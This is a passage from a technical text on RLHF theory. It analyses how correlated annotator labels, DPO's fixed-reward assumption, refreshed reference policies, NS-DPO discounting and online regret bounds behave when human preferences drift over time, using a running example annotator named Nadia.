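Labels from the same person tend to resemble each other, which violates independence even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose each annotator gives $m$ labels, any two labels from the same annotator have correlation $\rho_c$, and labels from different annotators are independent. If a single label has variance $s^2$, the average of all $n$ labels has variance

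$$\frac{s^2}{n}\big[1+(m-1)\rho_c\big].$$

The factor in brackets is called the design effect. With 100,000 comparisons from 100 annotators, $m=1{,}000$, and a modest correlation of 0.05 gives a design effect of $1+999\times0.05=50.95$. For estimating an average, the 100,000 labels are about as informative as 2,000 independent ones, and the true error margin is about seven times the one calculated by assuming independence.

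Collecting more labels from the same annotators barely helps. If each gives 2,000 labels instead of 1,000, the equivalent number of independent labels rises only from 1,963 to 1,981, and with 100 annotators it can never exceed $100/0.05=2{,}000$. Spreading the original 100,000 comparisons over 1,000 annotators raises the equivalent number to about 16,800.

How correlated labels affect a reward model's error depends on the kind of correlation. When labels are dependent, the terms $\mathbb{E}[e_ie_j]\,v_i^\top\Sigma^{-1}v_j$ with $i\ne j$ in the proof of Zhu and colleagues' bound are no longer zero. If an annotator tends to choose the answer on the left, the labels are correlated, but random ordering makes these terms cancel on average. If the annotator likes long answers more than most people do, the errors favour longer answers in every comparison, so the terms add up. Adding annotators reduces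 this error only if they represent the people whose preferences the developer wants to learn.

Developers can also create dependent labels by splitting one ranking into several comparisons. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, labellers ranked $K$ responses at a time, and each ranking gave $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons. A ranking of four responses gives six comparisons, which aren't independent because ranking A above B and B above C also puts A above C. Zhu and colleagues' bound for this method uses the number of rankings as $n$, not the number of comparisons, but it still assumes that separate rankings are independent, including those by the same labeller.

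*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analyzes dependence within prompts for numerical ratings rather than votes. The dataset has $N_x$ prompts with $N_a$ rated answers each, or $N=N_xN_a$ ratings. The prompts are i.i.d., and the answers to each prompt are i.i.d. given that prompt. The rating errors are independent given all the prompts and answers. But the full set of ratings isn't i.i.d., because ratings of answers to the same prompt all depend on that prompt.

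They compare a learner that fits the ratings directly with one that fits differences between ratings of answers to the same prompt. For a finite set $\mathcal F$ of candidate reward functions, the mean squared error of the second method, after subtracting each prompt's average, is at most a constant times

$$\left(\frac{F^2}{N_x}+\frac{\sigma_r^2+FR_{\max}}{N}\right)\log\frac{|\mathcal F|}{\delta},$$

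where $F$ is the largest absolute value of any candidate function, $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute rating, and $\sigma_r^2$ bounds the variance of the rating errors. Raising the number of answers per prompt from ten to a hundred makes the $1/N$ term ten times smaller but leaves the $1/N_x$ term unchanged. A developer who counted every rating as an independent observation would miss this limit.

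Using differences also removes any amount that a prompt adds equally to the ratings of all its answers. When a model is fitted directly to the ratings, the bound includes an error from these amounts that doesn't shrink with more data. Using differences would also remove the effect of rising standards if people rated all the answers to a prompt at the same time, but it wouldn't remove a change in which answer they prefer. For linear rewards, neither method is always better, because taking differences removes the bias but can increase the variance.

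Lee and colleagues' analysis doesn't cover dependence between one annotator's labels on different prompts. An annotator with an unusually strong preference for long answers would make similar errors throughout the dataset, so the errors wouldn't be independent even if every prompt were new.

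## The fixed reward in the KL-regularized objective and in direct preference optimization

After fitting a reward model, the developer trains the policy to score well on it. Training on the score alone could push the policy towards text unlike anything the labellers judged, so developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before this step. The KL-regularized objective is

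$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more. In earlier sections $\beta$ measured how reliably people choose, but from here on it is the strength of the penalty, and people's reliability is fixed at 1.

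Developers usually maximize $J$ with reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows how to reach the same optimum directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The derivation of direct preference optimization (DPO) relies on a fixed reward in three places.

### Deriving the optimal policy

Take one prompt and leave $x$ out of the notation. A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ keeps the probabilities summing to one. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

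$$r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-\beta-\lambda=0,$$

and solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\Big)\,\exp\!\Big(-1-\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\Big).$$

The last factor is the same for every response, so it must be whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. With the prompt restored,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

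The expected reward is linear in $\pi$ and the penalty is strictly convex, so the maximum is unique. Zeng and colleagues derive the same formula from an economic model of a person who maximizes reward minus a cost of departing from a default. The formula describes Boltzmann choice with the reference policy as the default.

Suppose Nadia scores a 400-word answer (A) three points above a 100-word answer (B), and the reference policy produces each half the time. With $\beta=1$, the optimal policy produces A at odds of $e^3$, or about 20 to 1. With $\beta=3$, the odds are about 2.7 to 1.

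The derivative treats $r(y)$ as a constant. If changing $\pi$ also changed the rewards, the equation would need another term. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explicitly states the assumption that the reward model and the reference model are fixed and only the target policy varies.

### From the optimal policy to the DPO loss

The formula is hard to use directly because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues take logarithms and solve for the reward instead:

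$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Substituting this expression for both responses gives

$$P(y\succ y'\mid x)=\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}\Big).$$

The normalizer $Z(x)$ cancels because both responses answer the same prompt and the same reward judges both of them.

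Maximum likelihood then gives a loss in which the policy is the only unknown. With $y_i$ for the winner of the $i$-th comparison and $y_i'$ for the loser, it is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)=-\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x_i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i'\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i'\mid x_i)}\Big).$$

The policy that minimizes this loss is the optimal policy for the reward that best explains the labels. Deploying it makes sense only if the developer also wants to maximize that reward. In two-stage RLHF, a developer who knew that preferences had changed could adjust the reward model before training the policy on it, but DPO has no such step. Rafailov and colleagues assume a static dataset of comparisons generated by one latent reward.

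Rafailov et al. call $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ the implicit reward, and prove under mild assumptions that it can represent any reward function up to an added term that depends only on the prompt. Such a term changes neither the choice probabilities nor the optimal policy, so a rise in standards that lowers the scores of all responses to a prompt equally is harmless.

The original DPO experiments did not all meet the condition that the same reward should generate the labels and judge the result. In a test on film reviews, a fixed sentiment classifier did both. DPO achieved a higher reward at a given KL divergence than PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm, even when PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores. In a summarization test, people supplied the labels and GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of the comparisons and PPO 57%.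 Neither test included a change in preferences.

### If the reward depends on the policy

Write $r_\pi(y)$ for a reward that depends on the policy. The condition for a maximum becomes

$$r_\pi(y)+\sum_{y'}\pi(y')\frac{\partial r_\pi(y')}{\partial\pi(y)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-\beta-\lambda=0.$$

The new sum measures how giving $y$ more often changes the rewards of all the responses the policy gives. Unless this sum is the same for every $y$, the exponential formula no longer satisfies the condition. The expected reward is also no longer linear in $\pi$, so the derivative may be zero at several points, some of which may not be maxima.

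Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, study a reward of this kind in the game that Munos and colleagues proposed for preferences that don't fit a Bradley-Terry model. People's choices are constant, but a response's reward is its probability of beating a response drawn from the policy, $P(y\succ\pi)$. The equilibrium between two copies of the policy satisfies

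$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\!\Big(\frac{P(y\succ\pi)}{\beta}\Big).$$

This looks like the earlier formula, but $\pi$ is now on both sides, so Zhou and colleagues need an iterative algorithm to solve for it.

The equilibrium doesn't maximize the policy's own expected reward minus the penalty. Any policy wins exactly half the time against itself, so its expected reward is always one half, and the maximum is at $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, where the penalty is zero. In the condition for a maximum, the new sum equals $1-P(y\succ\pi)$, which cancels the differences in reward between responses. The equilibrium is still the right target for Zhou and colleagues, who want a policy that competes well against any opponent.

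When the policy changes what people want, a solution of the exponential formula is performatively stable, meaning that it is optimal for the preferences that deploying it produces. It may not be performatively optimal, because another policy could score higher under the preferences that deploying that other policy would produce.

### If two answers in a pair face different rewards

Some platforms collect ratings rather than side-by-side votes. Suppose a developer builds a comparison from an answer $y$ that Nadia rated in June under reward $r_1$ and an answer $y'$ that she rated in July under $r_2$. The difference in reward is then

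$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_1^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_2^*(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}+\beta\log\frac{Z_1(x)}{Z_2(x)}.$$

The expression now contains two optimal policies, and the normalizers don't cancel. If Nadia's standards rose by one point between June and July, the two policies are the same but the last term equals 1. For two equally good answers, the Bradley-Terry model then gives the one from June a probability of $\sigma(1)\approx0.73$ of winning, so DPO would learn to prefer whatever the older answers had in common.

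The problem doesn't arise when she votes on two answers side by side, even if her reward changes from month to month. Each date $t$ has its own normalizer $Z_t(x)$, which cancels in every comparison made on that date.

### If the reward changes only with time

Suppose that the deployed policy has no effect on $\theta$, which changes for other reasons. The derivation then holds separately for every date,

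$$\pi_t^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_t(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

but a label from date $t$ carries information about $\pi_t^*$, while the developer wants $\pi_T^*$ for the current date $T$.

Because of the exponential, a moderate change in votes can nearly reverse the policy. In the example where Nadia picks A over B 90% of the time in the first half of the year and 40% in the second, she picks A 65% of the time overall. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reference policy that gives each answer equally often, DPO trained on the pooled labels produces a policy that gives A 99.8% of the time, while the optimal policy for her current preference gives it 1.7% of the time. An error of $\Delta$ in the difference between two rewards multiplies the policy's odds by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, so a larger $\beta$ reduces the error's effect, but it also limits how far the policy can follow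 a correct reward.

Collecting new labels and retraining from the original reference would solve the problem, because the formula for $\pi_T^*$ does not depend on earlier rewards. But developers who train in rounds often start each round from the latest model and use that model as the new reference.

### What a refreshed reference policy accumulates

Let $\pi_0$ be the original model and $r_k$ the reward in round $k$. Suppose the developer estimates each $r_k$ perfectly and uses the previous round's policy as the reference. Applying the formula repeatedly gives

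$$\pi_k\propto\pi_{k-1}\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_k}{\beta}\Big)\propto\pi_{k-2}\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_{k-1}+r_k}{\beta}\Big)\propto\dots\propto\pi_0\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_1+r_2+\dots+r_k}{\beta}\Big).$$

The policy is optimal for the sum of all the rewards so far. If Nadia prefers A by three points in the first round and B by three points in the second, the sum is zero for both answers and the policy returns to $\pi_0$, even though she now prefers B and the developer knows it.

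With a constant reward, the accumulation is useful. After $k$ rounds the policy is the one that a single round with penalty $\beta/k$ would have produced, so it gets closer to maximizing the reward with each round. For this reason, *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) presents the choice of reference as a choice between optimizing the regularized objective, by keeping the reference fixed, and optimizing the reward without regularization, by updating it every round. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) likewise describes refreshed rounds as accumulating "reward tilts" relative to the first policy. Its setting is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as whether an answer to a problem is correct. Summing such a reward does no harm because correctness doesn't change from one round to the next.

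*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) shows that each refreshed round brings the policy closer to the optimum $\pi^*$ implied by one source of preferences:

$$D_{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{k+1})\le D_{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_k)-D_{KL}(\pi_{k+1}\|\pi_k).$$

Substituting the update into the left-hand side shows where this needs a fixed reward. The exact relation is

$$D_{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{k+1})=D_{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_k)-D_{KL}(\pi_{k+1}\|\pi_k)-\frac1\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{k+1}}[r]\Big),$$

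where $r$ is the reward used in that round. The inequality follows because $\pi^*$ earns at least as much of this reward as any other policy. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy for what Nadia will want next year, it may earn less of this year's reward than $\pi_{k+1}$ does, and a round of training can then move the policy further away from it.

Refreshing also has a computational advantage. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures a policy's response coverage by averaging $1/\pi(\mathcal Y_x^*\mid x)$ over prompts, where $\mathcal Y_x^*$ is the set of optimal responses to prompt $x$. For each prompt, this ratio is the average number of samples the policy needs to produce an optimal response. The paper constructs a problem with one prompt where the starting model needs at most six samples on average. But ordinary gradient ascent on the expected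 reward makes the optimal response exponentially rare before its probability recovers, even as the average reward keeps rising. The number of steps needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward therefore grows exponentially in $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$.

A penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't prevent this, because the penalty must be weak for the policy to get near the best reward. If the developer keeps resetting the reference model to the latest policy, each round can use a strong penalty, and the policy still reaches the optimum after enough rounds. Huang and colleagues prove this for a single reward function $r(x,y)$.

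When preferences reverse, resets make coverage worse. After ten rounds in which Nadia prefers A by three points, with $\beta=1$, the odds of A over B are $e^{30}$, so the policy would need about $10^{13}$ samples to produce B once. The calculation so far assumed that the developer learns each new reward perfectly, but if the policy supplies the answers for comparison, Nadia will never see B and can't vote for it.

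Anchoring part of each update to the original model reduces the problem. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026), the target for the next round mixes the first and latest policies. With a reward in place of the paper's advantage (the reward minus a baseline, which cancels if it depends only on the prompt), the update is

$$\pi_k\propto\pi_0^{\alpha}\,\pi_{k-1}^{1-\alpha}\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_k}{\beta}\Big)\propto\pi_0\exp\!\Big(\frac1\beta\sum_{j=1}^k(1-\alpha)^{k-j}r_j\Big).$$

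The policy now discounts old rewards instead of adding all rewards with equal weight. Setting $\alpha=1$ keeps the reference fixed, and $\alpha=0$ refreshes it completely. The table gives the probability of B in each round if Nadia prefers A by three points for three rounds and then B by three points, again with $\beta=1$ and equal starting probabilities.

| Round | Nadia wants | Fixed reference | Refreshed reference | Mixture with α = 0.5 |
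|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | A | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 2 | A | 4.7% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| 3 | A | 4.7% | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| 4 | B | 95.3% | 0.2% | 59.3% |
| 5 | B | 95.3% | 4.7% | 96.0% |
| 6 | B | 95.3% | 50.0% | 99.0% |
| 7 | B | 95.3% | 95.3% | 99.5% |

With full refreshing, the policy takes as many rounds to return to its starting point as it spent moving away. The mixture limits the delay, however long Nadia preferred A. If $\alpha=0.1$ and the policy has settled on A, it takes seven rounds to favour B.

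*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) uses an update of the same form for conversations with several turns, but replaces the reward with a value that depends on the current policy. This is because the value of a reply depends on how the policy will continue the conversation. The terms in the sum can therefore change from round to round even if people's preferences stay the same.

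### Discounting old labels with NS-DPO

Son and colleagues address outdated labels with non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO). They let the reward $r(x,y,t)$ depend on the date $t$ and use labels from dates 1 to $T-1$ to estimate the policy $\pi_T^*$ that maximizes the KL-regularized objective for $r(x,y,T)$. This objective involves only the date $T$, so the DPO derivation applies unchanged, and the reward at $T$ equals $\beta\log(\pi_T^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a normalizer that cancels in comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

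The labels, however, come from the rewards at earlier dates. NS-DPO fits them as if they came from the reward at $T$, but gives older ones less weight:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{NS}}(\pi)=-\sum_{i=1}^n g^{\,T-t_i-1}\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x_i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i'\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i'\mid x_i)}\Big),$$

where $t_i$ is the date of the $i$-th label and $g$ is between 0 and 1. As $g$ approaches 1, this becomes ordinary DPO. With $g=0.95$, a label loses half its weight in about 13.5 periods.

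Suppose Nadia compares A and B once in each of 100 periods. She prefers A by three points for the first 80 and B by three points for the last 20. On average, A wins 77% of the comparisons, so ordinary DPO learns that A is better by 1.2 points. With $g=0.95$, the labels from the first 80 periods have 35% of the total weight, and NS-DPO learns that B is better by 0.5 points, which matches the direction of her current preference but underestimates its strength.

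The gradient of the DPO loss shows why old labels have such a lasting effect. It weights each comparison by $\sigma(\hat r(y_i')-\hat r(y_i))$, where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward, so the comparisons that the model currently gets wrong have the most influence. Once the model has fully learned Nadia's new preference, these are mainly the comparisons with old labels. A vote for A then has a weight of 0.95 and a vote for B a weight of 0.05. With $g=0.95$, an old vote has to be 59 periods older than a new one before it has less influence.

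### The regret bound

Son and colleagues analyse policies of the form $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\exp(\theta\cdot\phi(x,y))$ with $d$ known features. They assume that parameters and features have bounded length, that each date's optimal policy corresponds to one parameter vector, and that the reference policy's responses vary in every direction of the feature space. Every period must contribute a number of labels between two positive constants, so the total $n$ is proportional to $T$. The parameter may move in any way within a known variation budget:

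$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\|_2\le B_T.$$

Their proof splits the estimation error into a learning part, caused by having finitely many random labels, and a tracking part, caused by drift. Leaving out constants and the effect of regularization, the bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{B_T}{T(1-g)^{3/2}}\sqrt{\frac dn}.$$

This bounds the error on the discounted data. The regret, which here means the expected reward lost at date $T$ relative to $\pi_T^*$, can be larger by a factor of order $\sqrt{T(1-g)}$, because the discounted data contain less information than the full log. Stronger discounting therefore increases the learning error in the final bound but reduces the tracking error. Son and colleagues choose $g=1-\sqrt{B_T/(dT)}$ and conclude that, up to logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of order

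$$d\,B_T^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4}.$$

Analyses with a constant reward typically give a bound that shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes four times as many labels. Halving the NS-DPO bound takes sixteen times as many if $B_T$ stays the same. The rate is slower because of the discounting, which makes the weights of all the periods add up to only about $1/(1-g)$. With this choice of $g$, that sum grows like $\sqrt T$. For example, with one feature, a budget of 1 and 10,000 periods, the whole log has the weight of 100 recent periods. The random error shrinks as the inverse square root of this effective amount of data, and therefore as $n^{-1/4}$.

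The bound approaches zero only if $B_T$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$, the same kind of condition as in Cha's bound for decisions over time. If preferences keep changing at a constant rate, $B_T$ grows in proportion to $n$ and the bound becomes useless.

The theorem also needs a condition that Son and colleagues don't state. Suppose Nadia's preference is constant through date $T-1$ and reverses before date $T$. This can satisfy all their assumptions with a constant $B_T$, but no label reflects the reversal. The regret then stays the same however large $n$ becomes, while the bound falls to zero. The proof averages each change over all $T$ periods, and this step fails for changes near the end. The tracking bound does follow if the preference drifts evenly, by about $B_T/T$ in each period.

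### Experiments with simulated drift

Son and colleagues tested NS-DPO by fine-tuning Meta's language model Llama-2-7B on three kinds of data with artificial dates. They measured accuracy as the share of new comparisons at $T=101$ in which the preferred response had the higher implicit reward.

The first experiment used survey questions on global issues, with answer frequencies by country. The labels followed opinion in the United States for the first third of the 100 periods, then moved gradually to opinion in Germany, Japan or Brazil and stayed there for the last third. NS-DPO scored above 60% and ordinary DPO about 55%. Adding the date to the prompt, which in principle lets the model learn a different preference for each period, didn't help ordinary DPO much. The researchers kept only answers whose frequencies differed by at least 0.2 between the two countries, so the experiment shows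 the benefit for questions on which opinion changed substantially.

The second experiment used 10,000 comparisons, labelled by one reward model up to a change point and by another after it. The change came at period 51, 66 or 81, and the two models disagreed on 50% to 100% of the comparisons. With a late change and strong disagreement, NS-DPO was up to 20 percentage points more accurate. On the 500 test comparisons, sampling error for an accuracy near 50% is about 4 points either way, too small to explain a gap of that size. The two methods performed about equally well when the reward models disagreed on 70% of comparisons or fewer, and also when the second model labelled everything. The latter result suggests that discounting reduces accuracy little when preferences are constant and data are plentiful.

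In the third experiment, the labels changed from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety. NS-DPO again did better after late changes, and its advantage exceeded 10 points when the change was gradual. For sudden changes, however, the researchers set $g$ with a formula that includes the date of the change, which a developer would have to estimate. The choice of $g$ mattered less in a simpler simulation with eight features, where accuracy stayed above 80% for any $g$ from 0.5 to 0.97.

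These results show that discounting works when the old and new preferences are known to conflict and every label has the right date. The experiments don't measure how much real preferences drift. They also don't measure the quality of the responses the trained models generate, since accuracy measures only how the models rank existing responses.

### What NS-DPO still holds fixed

NS-DPO assumes that the reward changes exogenously, so the policy being trained has no effect on $r(x,y,T)$. The labels come from a log that is complete before training starts. If deploying the new policy changes what people want, the estimate can be out of date from the first day. NS-DPO also keeps the reference policy constant over time.

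Each label needs a reliable date, and every period must contain at least one label. If Nadia stops voting in October, her latest votes still get the largest weights in December, but they are two months old. Lowering $g$ doesn't help, because it makes the estimate depend on fewer labels without making any of them more recent.

The method also targets the latest preference. Son and colleagues mention that discounting by distance from another date would target that date's preference instead, but the loss can't determine which preference should count.

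If a developer runs NS-DPO every month with last month's model as the reference, the resulting policy is optimal for the sum of the monthly rewards, even if each run estimates the current reward correctly. NS-DPO discounts old labels in the loss but does not discount the old rewards already built into the reference policy.

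## The fixed preference oracle in regret bounds for online and iterative RLHF

In online RLHF, unlike in NS-DPO, the developer collects labels during training, and people compare answers written by the current policy. Theorists measure such a learner by its regret, the total reward it loses while learning. Most regret bounds assume a preference oracle, an idealized labeller who answers every query according to one fixed probability law.

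### One round of online RLHF

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual procedure. In round $t$, the learner draws a prompt from $\rho$ and two answers from its current policy $\pi_t$. It asks the oracle which answer is better and adds the label to the dataset. It then refits the reward model to all the labels collected so far and computes the policy $\pi_{t+1}$ that maximizes the KL-regularized objective for the new reward.

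Let $J(\pi)$ be that objective for the true reward $r^*$, and let $\pi^*$ be the policy that maximizes it. The regret after $T$ rounds is

$$\text{Reg}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_t)\big].$$

This is static regret, because the comparator is the same $\pi^*$ in every round. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per round goes to zero. For example, a regret of $\sqrt T$ means a total loss of 100 points over 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round.

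The learner also has to explore. If a few unlucky early votes make B look bad, a policy based on them may stop producing B, and then no new votes can correct the mistake. The usual remedy is optimism, which means preferring answers that could still turn out to be good. The method in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* applies optimism when fitting the reward function, by favouring functions under which some policy would score highly. Its regret is of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors.

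Optimistic exploration can fail even with a fixed preference oracle. Li and Yan (2025) prove in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that some optimistic methods keep collecting comparisons that don't resolve the most important uncertainties. The regret of these methods can grow linearly for an exponentially long time.

### A proof of logarithmic regret

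Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, prove a much smaller bound, which grows only with the logarithm of $T$. They analyse numerical ratings, $z_i=r^*(x_i,y_i)+\varepsilon_i$, and say that known techniques extend the result to comparisons. They assume the true reward belongs to a known family of $N$ functions with values between 0 and 1.

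The proof begins by pooling. After round $t$, the learner fits all its ratings by least squares:

$$\hat r_t=\arg\min_r\sum_{i=1}^{t}\big(r(x_i,y_i)-z_i\big)^2.$$

Since $\hat r_t$ fits the ratings at least as well as $r^*$ does, expanding the squares gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^t(\hat r_t-r^*)^2\le 2\sum_{i=1}^t\varepsilon_i\,(\hat r_t-r^*),$$

with both functions evaluated at $(x_i,y_i)$. The right-hand side is probably small, because each error $\varepsilon_i$ has mean zero given everything that happened before it. The queries can therefore depend on earlier labels, as they must in online learning.

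The learner then builds a confidence set of every function whose total squared distance from $\hat r_t$ on past queries is below a threshold. The threshold depends on $T$ only through $\log T$. With high probability, the set contains $r^*$ in every round.

The third step is optimism. For each answer, the learner computes a bonus $b_t(x,y)$, which is large if functions that nearly agree on the past queries can still disagree about this answer. It then deploys

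$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\frac{\hat r_t(x,y)+b_t(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

Because $r^*$ is in the confidence set, $\hat r_t+b_t$ is at least as high as $r^*$ for every answer.

Finally, Zhao and colleagues show that the loss in each round is at most $4/\beta$ times the expected squared bonus of the round before. The sum of the squared bonuses can't exceed a limit set by the eluder dimension $d_{\mathcal R}$, which measures how often new queries can surprise a learner that remembers all the old ones. The regret is therefore at most of order

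$$\frac{d_{\mathcal R}}{\beta}\log\frac{NT}{\delta}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The squares come from the KL penalty, which makes the regularized objective curved near its maximum, so an error of $\Delta$ in the reward causes a loss of about $\Delta^2/\beta$. Earlier proofs did not use this curvature and summed the bonuses instead of their squares, which gives a regret bound of order $\sqrt T$.

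Now suppose that a different reward $r_i$ produced each rating, and that the learner wants the current one, $r_t$. The inequality from the pooling step gains an extra term on the right,

$$2\sum_{i=1}^t(r_i-r_t)(\hat r_t-r_t),$$

which doesn't average out. The confidence set may then exclude $r_t$, so the optimistic reward can be too low for the very answer that is now best. The comparator is also wrong, because no single $\pi^*$ is best in every round.

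The limit on the sum of the squared bonuses still holds, because it depends on the queries and not on the labels. This does harm under drift, because the bonuses keep shrinking after Nadia changes her mind, giving the learner less and less reason to try the answer she now wants.

### Greedy sampling and general preferences

In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) show that the learner doesn't need a bonus. In each round, their algorithm draws one answer from the current policy and the other from the reference policy. It then fits an estimate to all the labels by maximum likelihood and deploys the policy that is optimal for the unmodified estimate. The regret is again of order $\log T$.

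This works because the KL penalty forces the policy to keep exploring. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy for any such reward gives each answer at least $e^{-1/\beta}$ times its probability under the reference policy. This multiplier is 37% at $\beta=1$ but only 0.005% at $\beta=0.1$. The bound therefore includes a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$. A related analysis, *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026), also assumes that the features vary enough in every direction, and leaves open whether greedy sampling keeps such low regret under weaker conditions.

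Wu and colleagues prove their result for general preferences as well as for the Bradley-Terry model. In the general case, the learner has no scalar reward to estimate. It instead estimates $P^*(x,y,y')$, the probability that response $y$ is preferred to $y'$ for prompt $x$, and deploys the equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete to produce the preferred response. The loss in a round is how much worse the deployed policy does against its toughest opponent than the equilibrium policy would. Dropping the scalar reward allows preferences to form cycles, but $P^*$ is still the same in every round, so the learner pools all its labels to estimate one $P^*$ and compares every policy with one equilibrium.

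Zhou and colleagues' algorithm for the same game also uses a single preference matrix throughout. Each update takes a trial step, then uses the win rates against the trial policy to take the actual step. The distance to the equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor per update. Random errors in the win rates leave an error that grows with their variance, but they don't slow the convergence. The algorithm stores no old labels, so if preferences changed and someone supplied the new win rates, it would move to the new equilibrium. If the win rates came from a log that pooled old and new labels, it would converge to the equilibrium of a mixture of old and new preferences.

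### A preference that flips halfway

Suppose Nadia takes part in 10,000 rounds of Wu and colleagues' procedure. She picks A over B 90% of the time in the first 5,000 rounds and 10% of the time afterwards. The reference policy writes each answer equally often, so about half the rounds compare A with B, both before and after the change. The table shows what the learner does with $\beta=0.1$, ignoring random error. The best policy for her new preference almost never gives A.

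| Round | Share of votes for A so far | Probability that the policy gives A | Loss per round |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5,001 | 90% | nearly 100% | 2.20 |
| 6,250 | 74% | 99.997% | 2.20 |
| 7,500 | 63% | 99.6% | 2.19 |
| 8,750 | 56% | 91% | 1.97 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 50% | 1.03 |

The loss over the second half is about 10,000 points, an average of one per round over the whole run. If the run is twice as long and the flip still comes halfway, the loss doubles. Regret is therefore linear in $T$, even though the learner keeps getting votes that contradict its policy.

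The old answer lasts longer if the old preference was stronger or the new one is weaker. If Nadia picks A with probability $p$ before the change and $q$ after it, A keeps its majority for $(p-\tfrac12)/(\tfrac12-q)$ times as long as the old preference lasted. This is four times as long when $q$ is 40% as when it is 10%.

The outcome can be even worse if the current policy generates both answers. By round 5,000, the odds that a greedy learner generates A are about 3.5 billion to one, so it would almost certainly never show her the pair again.

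Static regret may not reveal any of this. When the reward changes, it compares the learner with the single policy that does best over all the rounds together. *ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022) gives an example with two answers, where the first always wins until round $T/2$ and the second always wins after that. A learner that always gives the first answer has almost no regret against either fixed answer, because each wins half the time, but its regret is proportional to $T$ against a comparator that switches at $T/2$.

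### What it costs to follow a changing preference

The stricter measure is dynamic regret, which compares the learner with the best policy of each round. With $J_t$ for the objective under the reward of round $t$,

$$\text{DReg}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\max_\pi J_t(\pi)-J_t(\pi_t)\Big].$$

No algorithm can guarantee sublinear dynamic regret without some limit on how much preferences change. If a coin toss decides in each round which answer Nadia will want, her past votes don't help predict her next choice.

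Much of the theory concerns dueling bandits, in which a learner picks two of $K$ answers in each round and sees which one wins. The matrix $P_t$ contains the probability that each answer beats each other answer in round $t$. The learner's loss is the best answer's average probability of beating the two picks, minus one half.

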